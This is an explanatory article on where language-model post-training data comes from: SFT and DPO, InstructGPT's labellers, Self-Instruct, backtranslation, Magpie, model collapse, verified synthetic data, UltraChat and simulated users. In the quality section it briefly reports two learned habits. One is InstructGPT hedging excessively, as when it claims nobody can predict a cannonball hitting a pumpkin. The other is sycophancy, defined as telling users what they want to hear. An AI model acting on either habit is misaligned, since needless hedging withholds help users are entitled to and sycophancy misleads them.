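# Where post-training data comes from: self-generated instructions, teacher outputs and user preferences, and the quality risks of each

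## What post-training data is and who can supply it

Post-training is all the training a language model receives after pretraining, and it turns a text predictor into an assistant. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text, much of it from the web. This gives it broad knowledge and a tendency to continue whatever text it receives, including requests. It may therefore follow a question with another question, since that is a plausible continuation.

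OpenAI's GPT-3, a pretrained model with 175 billion parameters, behaved this way. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, and it produced three more story prompts. When they gave it a short program and asked what one list in it was for, it wrote four multiple-choice options and no answer. InstructGPT, the post-trained version, wrote the story and explained the list, though not quite correctly. GPT-3 answered the code question about half the time, so its failure was not simply a lack of knowledge.

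Post-training mostly uses two kinds of data. Instruction data consists of requests paired with answers. Preference data consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer marked as better.

### Training on answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given answers to given prompts. As Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, SFT keeps the loss function of pretraining but masks the tokens of the prompt, so that only the answer counts. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

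$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, assigns to the next token of the answer, given the prompt and the answer so far. A token with a probability of 90% adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with a probability of 1% adds about 4.6. The formula doesn't measure truth, so a false sentence in a training answer changes the weights in the same way as a true one. The model also learns the answer's tone and layout along with its content.

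### Training on comparisons

Good answers are hard to write, and for some requests (a poem, say) there is no single right one. Comparing two answers is often easier, which is why developers collect preference pairs. To train on them they need a way to turn "A is better than B" into numbers, and nearly all of them use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score $r$ and makes the probability that A beats B a logistic function of the difference:

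$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so the scores have no natural zero.

A reward model is a language model trained on preference pairs to produce such scores. Its loss is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, averaged over the pairs, where $y_w$ is the better answer and $y_l$ the worse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the assistant after SFT.

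Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the RLHF objective has a known best solution, and rearranged that solution to express the score through the trained model itself:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

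The number $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty for drifting is. The term $Z(x)$ is practically impossible to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains is a loss that needs only the pairs and two sets of probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}} \log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big)$$

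Here $\rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the log-ratio of an answer $y$. It is positive when the trained model assigns the answer a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative when it assigns a lower one.

Suppose that, for one pair, the log-ratio is +2 for the better answer and −1 for the worse one. The +2 means that the model now gives the better answer about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model does. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is $0.1 \times (2 - (-1)) = 0.3$. Since $\sigma(0.3) \approx 0.57$, the loss is $-\log 0.57 \approx 0.55$, down from 0.69 at the start of training, when both log-ratios were zero.

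Log-ratios of −1 and −4 would give the same margin and loss, even though the better answer would then be less likely than it was before training. A preference pair records only which answer is better, not whether either is good.

Wrong labels are especially harmful in DPO because it weights each pair by how strongly the model's current ranking disagrees with the label. If someone had marked the wrong answer as better in the example above, the margin would be −0.3, the loss 0.85, and the pair's weight 0.57 instead of 0.43. So as the model improves, mislabelled pairs get more weight than correct ones.

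### Whose answers are in the data

Data is on-policy if its answers were sampled from the model being trained, and off-policy if they came from anywhere else. The standard DPO procedure starts on-policy because the pairs come from the reference model. Many developers would rather reuse a public dataset, whose answers came from some other model. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers, which reduces the mismatch between the model and the data but doesn't eliminate it. The mismatch can matter a good deal in practice. Lambert recounts in his newsletter, Interconnects, that his former team at the AI company Hugging Face tried to transfer preference data from one model to another, on a small paid contract, and failed.

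A related weakness of SFT is that answers by another writer do not contain the mistakes the model will make, so the model gets no practice in recovering from them. One odd token leads into unfamiliar text, where the next error is more likely. Lambert's textbook chapter *Synthetic Data & Distillation* cites a result from imitation learning in which the total error can grow with the square of the sequence length. He treats it as an analogy for language models, not a guarantee, but it suggests that this weakness of off-policy data gets worse as answers get longer.

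### InstructGPT and its hired labellers

Histories of post-training data usually start with InstructGPT, from 2022. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. The contractors wrote answers for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then ranked four to nine model outputs for each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings and used its scores to train the language model with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

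| Training stage | Prompts written by labellers | Prompts from customers | What the labellers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | written answers |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | rankings |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | nothing |

The first figure somewhat overstates the dataset's size, because Ouyang and colleagues made several training examples from a single instruction by varying the worked examples inside it. Labellers still preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3.

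InstructGPT's training data came from customers, OpenAI's own models and hired labellers. Customers supplied most of the prompts for the later stages, and the models wrote the outputs that the labellers ranked. Only the labellers supplied example answers and judgements, and these became the bottleneck, rather than computing power. The final training run for the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

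Cost was one difficulty. Most comparisons for InstructGPT had only one labeller each "for cost reasons". Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while a label from a strong model costs less than a cent. In 2024 Interconnects estimated, partly from rumours, that Meta had spent $10 million to $20 million or more on preference data for the final version of its latest Llama model.

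Human data is also slow to collect. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of his post-training course that a typical contract costs about $500,000, and that the buyer throws out much of the first batches while the two sides work out what they want. Meta collected preferences in six rounds for Llama 3.1. Each round changes the model, so the old comparisons become more off-policy and people have to judge new answers.

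Lack of expertise is the hardest difficulty to solve with money. OpenAI generally told its labellers to skip items outside their competence, and none of the 19 who answered a survey had a doctorate. This did little harm when the task was to summarise an article, but it is a serious limit when the answer is a long proof or a large program. The written answers for InstructGPT averaged roughly 40 tokens and total about 620,000 tokens, while OpenThoughts 3, an open dataset of model-written reasoning from 2025, holds on the order of 10 billion tokens.

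### The three other sources

A developer who wants to hire fewer labellers can use the model itself to write new requests and answers from a few human-written examples, as in Self-Instruct (2022). The developer then filters the results. This is cheap and needs nobody's permission, but it is not obvious how a model could learn to do anything new from its own text.

A stronger model, the teacher, can supply what the model being trained, the student, lacks. Training the student on the teacher's outputs or output probabilities is called distillation. The teacher can also act as a judge that scores or compares answers, as GPT-4 did for the UltraFeedback dataset. Training data written wholly or partly by a model is called synthetic data.

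The remaining source is the people who use the model. They supply real requests, and some also judge the answers, either by clicking a thumbs-up button or by choosing between two answers side by side, as visitors to the website Chatbot Arena do. They are unpaid and know what they wanted, but they follow no labelling instructions and often cannot check whether an answer is true.

### What counts as quality

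Data quality here covers five properties, and InstructGPT already ran into trouble with most of them.

Post-training data should first of all be correct. An answer should be true and do what the request asked, and the marked answer in a preference pair should be the better one. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a second labeller would have chosen differently in roughly a quarter of the comparisons. Most comparisons had only one label, so there was no way to tell which ones these were. As a rule of thumb, Lambert says that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data has low noise and high bias. Random errors partly cancel out over many examples, but a judge's consistent errors do not, and the student model learns them.

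Diversity is the range of requests and answers. OpenAI limited each customer to 200 prompts and removed prompts that shared long openings, but gaps remained. For example, when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training set had too few questions with false premises.

A dataset can be large and varied and still not resemble what people ask for. The same team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to these models 78% and 79% of the time, respectively. The public collections leaned towards tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering. Those two categories made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made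 up about 57%. In this comparison, fit to real requests outweighed a large advantage in dataset size.

Unwanted habits are harder to see, because each example that teaches them can look fine. InstructGPT, for example, hedged too much. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. OpenAI had told its labellers to reward epistemic humility, which probably led them to reward hedging and the reward model to learn the same preference. Sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear rather than what is accurate, is another such habit.

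The last property is known origin, which covers who or what wrote each example, on what terms, and whether it overlaps with the tests. OpenAI notified customers that it might train on their prompts, and filtered personal information out of the training set. It also put each customer's prompts in either the training data or the test data, but not both. That guards against contamination, in which test questions appear in the training data and inflate test scores. The terms matter for synthetic data because several developers forbid others to train on their models' outputs.

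### How far current recipes rely on synthetic data

Synthetic text has largely replaced human writing as a source of instruction data. Lambert judges that strong models now write better answers than most people can at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. He thinks model collapse, in which repeated training on a model's own output narrows what it can produce, can mostly be avoided by filtering the data, using several teachers and including some human data. It is less clear whether synthetic data can replace human preference data. In academic experiments, synthetic preference pairs do about as well as human ones, but the leading laboratories still pay for human judgements and treat them as a competitive advantage.

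The newest recipes rely even more on models. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, describe a pattern that began with Xiaomi's MiMo Flash V2 in January 2026. The developer trains several specialist teachers, such as one for mathematics and one for coding. A single student then writes its own answers, and the relevant teacher corrects its probabilities token by token. This is on-policy distillation, since the student learns from teachers on text it wrote itself. DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra use more than ten teachers each. Not every developer has adopted the method, and GLM-5, from February 2026, still uses separate stages of reinforcement learning for reasoning, agentic tasks and general use.

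## Self-Instruct: a model writes its own instructions

In *Self-Instruct*, university researchers Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) turned GPT-3 into a passable assistant without hired labellers or customer data. They started with 175 example tasks, had GPT-3 write tens of thousands of new ones with answers, and then fine-tuned the same GPT-3 on them. Generating the data cost about $600, and fine-tuning cost $338. The GPT-3 that wrote the data had no post-training and could only continue text, so each step of the method gives it a text whose natural continuation is a piece of training data.

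### The pipeline

The team and their labmates at the University of Washington wrote 175 seed tasks, 25 of which are classification tasks. Each has an instruction and one example output, along with an input if the task needs one.

In the first step, GPT-3 writes new instructions. The prompt begins with "Come up with a series of tasks", lists eight instructions and ends at "Task 9:". GPT-3 then continues the list, up to Task 15. Six of the eight examples come from the human-written seeds and two from GPT-3's earlier output. The two generated examples are included for diversity, and the human-written majority presumably keeps the list from drifting.

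Next, GPT-3 labels each new instruction by whether it is a classification task, meaning one with a small, fixed set of possible answers. The prompt contains 31 labelled examples, 12 of them classification tasks.

The answer determines how GPT-3 writes the instances. For most tasks it writes the input first. Given "Sort the given list", it makes up a list and then sorts it. This input-first approach worked badly for classification. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, GPT-3 mostly wrote correct sentences, so nearly all the examples had the same label. A model trained on them could do well by always answering "correct". Wang and colleagues therefore used an output-first approach for classification tasks, in which GPT-3 lists the possible labels and then writes an input for each, such as one dialogue with a satisfied customer and one with an unsatisfied customer.

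Last come the filters. They discard:

- instructions too similar to one already in the pool
- instructions with words such as "image" or "graph", which usually point to tasks a text model can't do
- instructions that are too long or too short
- duplicate instances, and instances with the same input but different outputs
- outputs that merely repeat the input

Surviving instructions join the pool and can serve as examples in later prompts. None of the filters tests whether an answer is right.

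### What the similarity filter catches

The first filter uses ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. It finds the longest common subsequence (LCS) of two texts, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. It then divides by the lengths of the texts in words:

$$\text{ROUGE-L}(a,b) = \frac{2\cdot\text{LCS}(a,b)}{|a|+|b|}$$

A new instruction enters the pool only if it scores below 0.7 against every instruction already there. Suppose the pool contains "Write a poem about the sea", which has six words, and GPT-3 generates "Write a short poem about the ocean", which has seven. They share the subsequence "write a poem about the", so the score is 10/13, or 0.77, and the filter rejects the new instruction. "Compose verses describing the ocean" shares only "the" with the instruction in the pool, so it scores 2/11, or 0.18, and passes, even though the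 task is nearly the same.

The filter also wrongly rejects some instructions for different tasks because their wording is similar. "Translate this sentence into French" and "Translate this sentence into German" score 0.8, so only one can enter the pool, although a model needs different knowledge for each.

So the filter guarantees varied wording but not varied tasks. Wang and colleagues also used ROUGE-L to show that many of the new instructions overlap little with the seeds, but this too measures only wording. A count of verbs and their objects is more informative. The 20 most common verbs, each with its four most common objects, cover only 14% of the instructions.

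### Why half-wrong data still helped

The pipeline produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 instances. One of the researchers checked a random sample of 200 instructions, with one instance each. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases and the input suited it in 79%, but the output was correct and acceptable in only 58%. All three were valid in 54%.

In one failure, GPT-3 answered "What is your salary?" with Python code that returns a salary. The audit may also have been generous. One example it counts as fully valid explains how to tie shoelaces and tells the reader to wrap the lace around the shoe several times.

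The fine-tuned model nevertheless improved a great deal. The main test used 119 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a benchmark of language tasks, with 100 instances each. The score is again ROUGE-L, this time comparing the model's answer with a reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.8 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0's human-made task data | 37.9 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on its own data | 39.9 |
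| InstructGPT-001 | 40.8 |

InstructGPT-001 is an early version of InstructGPT that OpenAI fine-tuned on human-written answers. The researchers also wrote 252 requests of the kind users make and graded the answers themselves, without knowing which model wrote them. The self-trained model came within 5% of InstructGPT-001 in their count of acceptable answers, though OpenAI's two later versions did much better.

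GPT-3's low starting score explains a good part of this. Before tuning, its output was usually irrelevant and repetitive, and ran on too long. Such output scores very low on ROUGE-L, where a correct one-word answer followed by 99 more words gets about 2 out of 100. A model can therefore gain a lot just by learning to answer the request and then stop. A wrong answer in the right form can teach this nearly as well as a right one. Wang and colleagues found that most of the faulty examples were in the correct format or partly correct. The mistakes also vary from one example to the next, while nearly all the examples share the pattern of a request followed by a short, direct answer.

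The effect of dataset size fits this explanation. Gains on Super-NaturalInstructions levelled off after hundreds of instructions, while gains on the 252 user-style requests, which are more varied, nearly levelled off after 16,000.

Training on this data could not give the model abilities that GPT-3 lacked. When asked to rewrite "David wears a hat everyday" as an alliteration, the fine-tuned model returned the sentence almost unchanged. It gave the right kind of answer, a single sentence, but didn't do the task. The team also kept the generated instructions and inputs and had a stronger model, InstructGPT-003, rewrite all the outputs. GPT-3 trained on this version did 10% better, so the instructions were good enough to train a better model, and the original outputs had limited its performance. Alpaca, a 2023 dataset from Stanford, followed this approach and used a stronger model to write its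 data.

Wang and colleagues also expected gains mostly on tasks common in pretraining text, and warned that the process could amplify the model's social biases. The unbalanced grammar examples are a mild case of the same problem.

### Backtranslation: human answers, generated requests

If a model's answers are the weak part, one remedy is to take the answers from people and have the model write only the requests. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023), from Meta, did this with text from the web, which has many recipes, explanations and pieces of advice that would make good answers but lack a matching request. The name comes from machine translation, where developers pair a human-written sentence with a machine-generated source sentence in another language.

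The team started with 3,200 human-written pairs of requests and answers from the Open Assistant dataset. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA model on these pairs to predict the request from the answer. The fine-tuned model then wrote a request for each of 502,133 passages from a web crawl.

Many of the resulting pairs were poor, either because the passage was a bad answer or because the request didn't fit it. So a second copy of LLaMA, fine-tuned on the 3,200 pairs in the normal direction, rated every pair on a five-point scale. The team trained on the best pairs, used the improved model to rate every pair again, and repeated the training. The strictest selection kept 41,821 pairs, or about 8%.

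Adding more pairs improved the model only when they were selected this way. Training on the rater's choices helped even though the rater was not very accurate.

The final 65-billion-parameter model, Humpback, beat OpenAI's text-davinci-003 in 83.7% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. Guanaco, a model of the same size trained on 9,000 human-written examples from Open Assistant, won 71.8%.

The selected web pairs alone did no better than the human seed pairs alone, but the two together did much better, probably because the seeds show how an assistant writes and the web text adds range. Because web pages aren't written as replies, the team marked the two kinds of data with different system prompts (standing instructions placed before the request) so the model could tell them apart. The method also covers only what people publish as prose, and Humpback did badly on requests for unusual formats such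 as ASCII art.

### Magpie: requests without seeds

Backtranslation leaves the requests dependent on a small set of seeds. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) removed the seeds. A chat model receives every conversation in a fixed template: a marker that opens the user's turn, the request, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Xu and colleagues gave Llama-3-Instruct only the first marker. The model continues text, and a user's request normally follows that marker, so it wrote one. They then passed the request back to the model in the usual way and recorded its answer.

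It is a little surprising that this works, because SFT usually masks the request, so the model gets no direct training in writing one. Xu and colleagues suggest that models still memorise some of the distribution of requests, but they leave the question open.

Sampling the requests with a lot of randomness gave 3 million examples from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, at about $0.12 per thousand, and 1 million from the 70-billion-parameter version, at about $1.10 per thousand.

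Xu and colleagues compared Magpie with Self-Instruct by having the same 8-billion-parameter chat model produce 100,000 examples with each method, then training the untuned Llama 3 of that size separately on each set. The model trained on Magpie data won 20.2% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo, after a correction for answer length, while the model trained on Self-Instruct data won 7.2%. They attributed the difference to Self-Instruct's seed instructions, since most of the requests it generated had copied the seeds' patterns.

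Magpie measures similarity with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. This could catch the two differently worded requests for a sea poem, but Magpie's filters only required the distance to the nearest neighbour to be greater than zero, which removes little beyond exact repeats.

Most of the filters also kept the longest answers, so part of the apparent gain from filtering came from length. For the larger model's data, filtering raised the plain win rate from 22.2% to 29.5%, but the length-corrected rate only from 21.7% to 25.1%.

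More than half of the requests in the larger model's dataset are for information, and few require reasoning. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the model trained on the filtered data scored 47.9, while Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 71.7. Adding 150,000 generated examples of mathematics, code and reasoning raised the score to 63.1.

Magpie's larger limitation is that it needs an already tuned model, in this case one tuned on more than 10 million examples, whereas Self-Instruct starts from a model without post-training. Magpie recovers the results of Meta's post-training for use in another model, so it is closer to distillation than to self-improvement.

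### What happens when a model trains on its own output repeatedly

Self-Instruct trains GPT-3 on its own output once. A developer could repeat the process, using each tuned model to write the next dataset, but many such rounds risk model collapse.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) distinguish an early stage of collapse, in which a model loses rare content, from a late one, in which its output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. Sampling alone can cause this. Suppose one text in a thousand mentions a certain rare disease, and the next model trains on a thousand generated texts. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model has no example to learn from, and neither do its successors. In the simplest mathematical case, where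 each model copies its sample perfectly, the process always ends with a single value repeated forever.

For their language experiment, the team fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The tuned model then wrote a continuation for every passage, and the next generation trained on these continuations. After nine generations without any of the original text, perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) on real articles had risen by 20 to 28 points from a starting value of 34. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of various colours. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the models degraded only slightly.

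The setup was harsh in one respect, since each generation's text replaced the previous one's. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing data with accumulating it. The researchers trained small language models on a collection of simple children's stories, had each model write a new collection of the same size, and trained the next model from scratch. The error on held-out stories rose each round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when they were added to the old ones. The larger amount of data explained only part of the difference, because models still got worse, though more slowly, when the researchers replaced the old stories with a fully synthetic dataset that grew at the same pace.

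They also proved a version of this for linear regression. Under replacement, every round adds about the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. Under accumulation, the error added in round $i$ shrinks as $1/i^2$, and the sum $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots$ never exceeds 1.65. If the accumulated data is all synthetic, the added error shrinks only as $1/i$, and the total again grows without limit.

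Later work suggests that accumulation is only a partial solution. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a proof that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain regularity conditions. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a model trained on the accumulated data can still be worse than one trained only on real data. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a theoretical result in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further.

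The apparent conflict between that last result and Gerstgrasser and colleagues comes from different definitions of collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define it as error that keeps growing, while the 0.1% result concerns error that stops falling. A model's error can stop falling without growing, and this matters more to a developer who wants to improve the model rather than just keep it stable.

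### What checking the samples adds

In all of these experiments, the models trained on unfiltered output. A developer can instead check each sample and keep only the good ones. Sheen and Zhou (2026) analyze the effect of this filtering in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*. They study linear regression, which is far simpler than a language model but allows exact statements. A model with $d$ coefficients, estimated from $n$ real examples, generates $m$ synthetic answers with random noise of size $\sigma$. A perfect verifier accepts answers within a distance $\delta$ of the truth, and they refit the model on the accepted answers.

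Without the verifier, the refitted model's error above the unavoidable minimum is, up to constant factors,

$$\frac{d}{n} + \frac{d\sigma^2}{m}$$

The first term is the original model's error, and the second is new error from the added noise. More synthetic data shrinks the second term but doesn't change the first, so in this setting a model learns nothing from its own unchecked answers.

With the verifier, and with noise larger than both the threshold $\delta$ and the model's typical error, the result becomes

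$$\frac{d}{n}\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right)^4 + \frac{d\,\delta\sigma}{m}$$

Now the inherited error shrinks too. Halving $\delta$ cuts the first term sixteenfold if enough samples still pass. The verifier adds new information because each acceptance gives some information about the true answer. Each round of strict checking shrinks the original error's contribution by a constant factor, the opposite of what happens in collapse.

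The noise helps the model learn from questions it usually gets wrong. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, the verifier rejects every sample and the model never learns from that question. With some randomness, it occasionally reaches the right answer, and the verifier keeps that sample. If there is too little noise, the accepted samples come mostly from questions the model already answers well. If there is too much, few samples pass, and those that do are noisy. Sheen and Zhou compare the noise to sampling temperature, which controls how random a language model's answers are.

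If fine-tuning updates only some of the model's coefficients, as many lightweight methods do, tightening the threshold for accepting samples reduces the error at first but then increases it. This happens because the frozen coefficients keep their old errors, and fewer accepted samples remain to average out the effect.

The assumption of a perfect verifier roughly holds for mathematics problems with known answers and programs with good tests. For poems or advice, another model usually has to do the checking, as in UltraFeedback, and it makes mistakes of its own. Self-Instruct's filters test only novelty and form, not correctness, so its 58% rate of correct outputs is roughly what one would expect.

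Unchecked answers can still be useful. Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression*, study a student trained only on a teacher's predictions for new, unlabelled inputs. Their models use regularisation, a penalty on large coefficients, which Sheen and Zhou's do not. The student can then beat its teacher, but it can also do much worse. Combining the two models' predictions with the right weights is more reliable, and in the regression case it beats the teacher for almost every choice of penalties. Dang and colleagues show that the teacher's predictions and the unlabelled inputs are not enough to determine those weights, but that a small set of examples with true answers is enough.

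## UltraChat: two chatbots hold the conversation

Self-Instruct produces single requests, each with one answer, but people often reply to an answer with a follow-up question or a complaint. In 2023 a team at Tsinghua University generated whole conversations by having one instance of ChatGPT play the user and another play the assistant. Their dataset, UltraChat, contains 1.47 million English dialogues, and no person wrote any of the queries.

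Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*, compared this with asking ChatGPT to write a dialogue in a single pass, and found the single-pass dialogues less informative. They give two dialogues that open with the same question about the benefits and risks of coffee. In the single-pass version, the user then asks how much coffee counts as moderate, just picking up a word from the previous answer. In the UltraChat version, the user says morning coffee sometimes makes them jittery and asks how to avoid this. The UltraChat assistant's replies are also much longer, though not always right. For example, it recommends drinking water to flush out the caffeine faster, although the liver breaks down nearly all of it.

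### Where the opening lines came from

The first message sets a dialogue's topic, so the team put most of its effort into collecting varied opening messages. It divided them into three sectors by whether the user wants information, a new text, or help with an existing text.

For "Questions about the World", ChatGPT listed 30 broad topics from daily life and then 30 to 50 subtopics for each. It wrote 10 questions per subtopic and 10 more based on each of those questions, for a total of roughly 100,000 to 165,000. ChatGPT also wrote general, specific and related questions about 10,000 entities from Wikidata, a public database of people, places and things. The team chose the entities that occur most often in Wikipedia. Filtering and sampling left about 500,000 opening lines.

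For "Creation and Generation", the team chose 20 types of writing and had ChatGPT produce instructions for each. The team then fed about 80% of these instructions back to ChatGPT to get more detailed versions.

"Assistance on Existing Materials" covers tasks such as rewriting, translating and summarising. The team took 10,000 texts from C4, a large collection of web pages, and had ChatGPT write five instructions for each. They used seven templates to combine texts with instructions. Ding and colleagues report a total of 500,000 opening lines, but these figures give only 50,000 pairs of text and instruction, and using every template for every pair would give only 350,000 opening lines.

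This procedure covers many topics, but it uses no record of what people ask. Apart from the Wikidata entities and the web texts, the range of requests reflects ChatGPT's predictions of what a user might want.

### Keeping the simulated user in its role

When the user model received only the conversation so far, it tended to start acting as an assistant, which Ding and colleagues call "role exchange". For instance, it might respond to a list of coffee tips with more tips. This is to be expected when the prompt contains no instruction to act as a user, because ChatGPT's post-training taught it to give helpful answers.

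The team added prompts to make the model adopt various user personalities. For questions about the world, they also told it to write concise, meaningful messages that took account of the conversation so far. In the writing dialogues, they repeatedly reminded it that the purpose was to produce and refine a text.

To make the user sound more realistic, the team filtered the generated dialogues and removed excessive politeness, such as "Thank you" from the user and "You're welcome" from the assistant.

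### ChatGPT as the examiner

ChatGPT also rated a sample of 10,000 dialogues for coherence and gave them an average of 9.06 out of 10. Baize, another dataset of ChatGPT conversations, got the same score.

The team then fine-tuned Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on UltraChat to produce UltraLLaMA. ChatGPT graded the model's answers to more than 300 questions, most of them written by GPT-4. UltraLLaMA averaged 9.02, compared with 8.96 for Vicuna, the best open competitor, and 9.12 for ChatGPT.

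This is weak evidence, mainly because ChatGPT both generated the training data and scored the answers. If it wrongly accepts that water flushes out caffeine, it will not mark down a model trained on its output for repeating the claim, and it may well prefer answers in its own style. The lead over Vicuna is also tiny, at 0.06. The scores have standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.72, so with about 300 questions the standard error of the difference is roughly 0.07, treating the two sets of scores as independent. When ChatGPT compared two answers side by side, its verdicts depended noticeably on which one came first, so the team had to randomise the order.

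TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model can tell true statements from false ones, has fixed answers and so needs no such judge. UltraLLaMA and Vicuna both scored 54% on it. Vicuna was trained on conversations that real users had with ChatGPT and chose to share, so simulated users gave UltraLLaMA no visible advantage or disadvantage on this test.

### What the Zephyr team found in the data

A few months later, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues at Hugging Face (*ZEPHYR*, 2023) used UltraChat for the supervised stage of Zephyr, a chat model based on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral. They first trained on the full dataset. The resulting model often got capitalisation wrong. It also opened answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when the question was "How do I clean my car?"

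The disclaimer makes sense when ChatGPT gives it in answer to a question about its own life or tastes, which a simulated user with a personality may well ask. The student model learned the phrase without learning when to use it. The first few words of an answer are presumably the easiest to carry over to other questions, since they depend least on the topic. Once the student model has written the disclaimer, it continues the answer from there.

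The team used simple rules to correct capitalisation errors, which affected about 5% of the dataset. It then applied several filters that favoured helpful dialogues and removed the unwanted phrases. This left about 200,000 dialogues, roughly one in seven of the original set.

So a formatting fault in about one example in twenty was enough to affect the model's behaviour. ChatGPT's coherence scores were unlikely to reveal either habit, because a dialogue with a needless disclaimer is still coherent. The Zephyr team noticed the problem only by training a model and reading what it wrote. They did not publish benchmark scores from before the cleaning, so it is unclear how much the filters improved the model in other ways, or whether the discarded dialogues would have been useful.

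The cleaned data did teach the model to hold a conversation. After one pass over it, the model scored 6.64 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a two-turn chat test that GPT-4 grades. A version trained only on preferences, without this stage, scored 4.76 and kept printing the markers that separate speakers.

The supervised model's answers were not always correct. When a test question described a startup that spends $8,000 in its first year and half as much in its second, the model gave the total as $16,000 instead of $12,000. When asked how many helicopters a person can eat in one sitting, it replied that nobody can digest "an adult-sized helicopter" and that no specific number was known. The team picked these examples to show what a later preference stage improved, so they are not typical, but no step in UltraChat's construction checks for wrong sums or false premises.

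### How simulated users differ from real ones

UltraLLaMA's loss covered only the assistant's turns, as is usual in SFT, but the user's messages still determine which situations the model learns to handle. If simulated users never complain or make vague requests, the data contains no examples of how to respond well when real users do.

Researchers can measure the difference with WildChat, a public collection of conversations between ChatGPT and real people who got free access and agreed to share their chats. The original release has 478,498 conversations in English, with users from 192 countries. Most of these comparisons date from 2025 and 2026 and test newer models than the ChatGPT of 2023. They examine simulated users mainly as a way to evaluate chatbots, but the same differences would affect training data.

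In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) summarised the tasks in 1,000 real dialogues from WildChat and a similar collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, then had seven user simulators carry out the same tasks with a chatbot. The simulated users were mostly easier to deal with than the real ones. They expressed more joy, gave much more praise, and volunteered more about their lives and plans. GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 made between a fifth and a third as many language errors as real users, while GPT-5.2 came closer to the real users' error rate and in one setup slightly exceeded it.

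*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and again found the simulators too cooperative and too similar to one another. They made the tasks easier, so AI agents succeeded more often with simulators than with real people.

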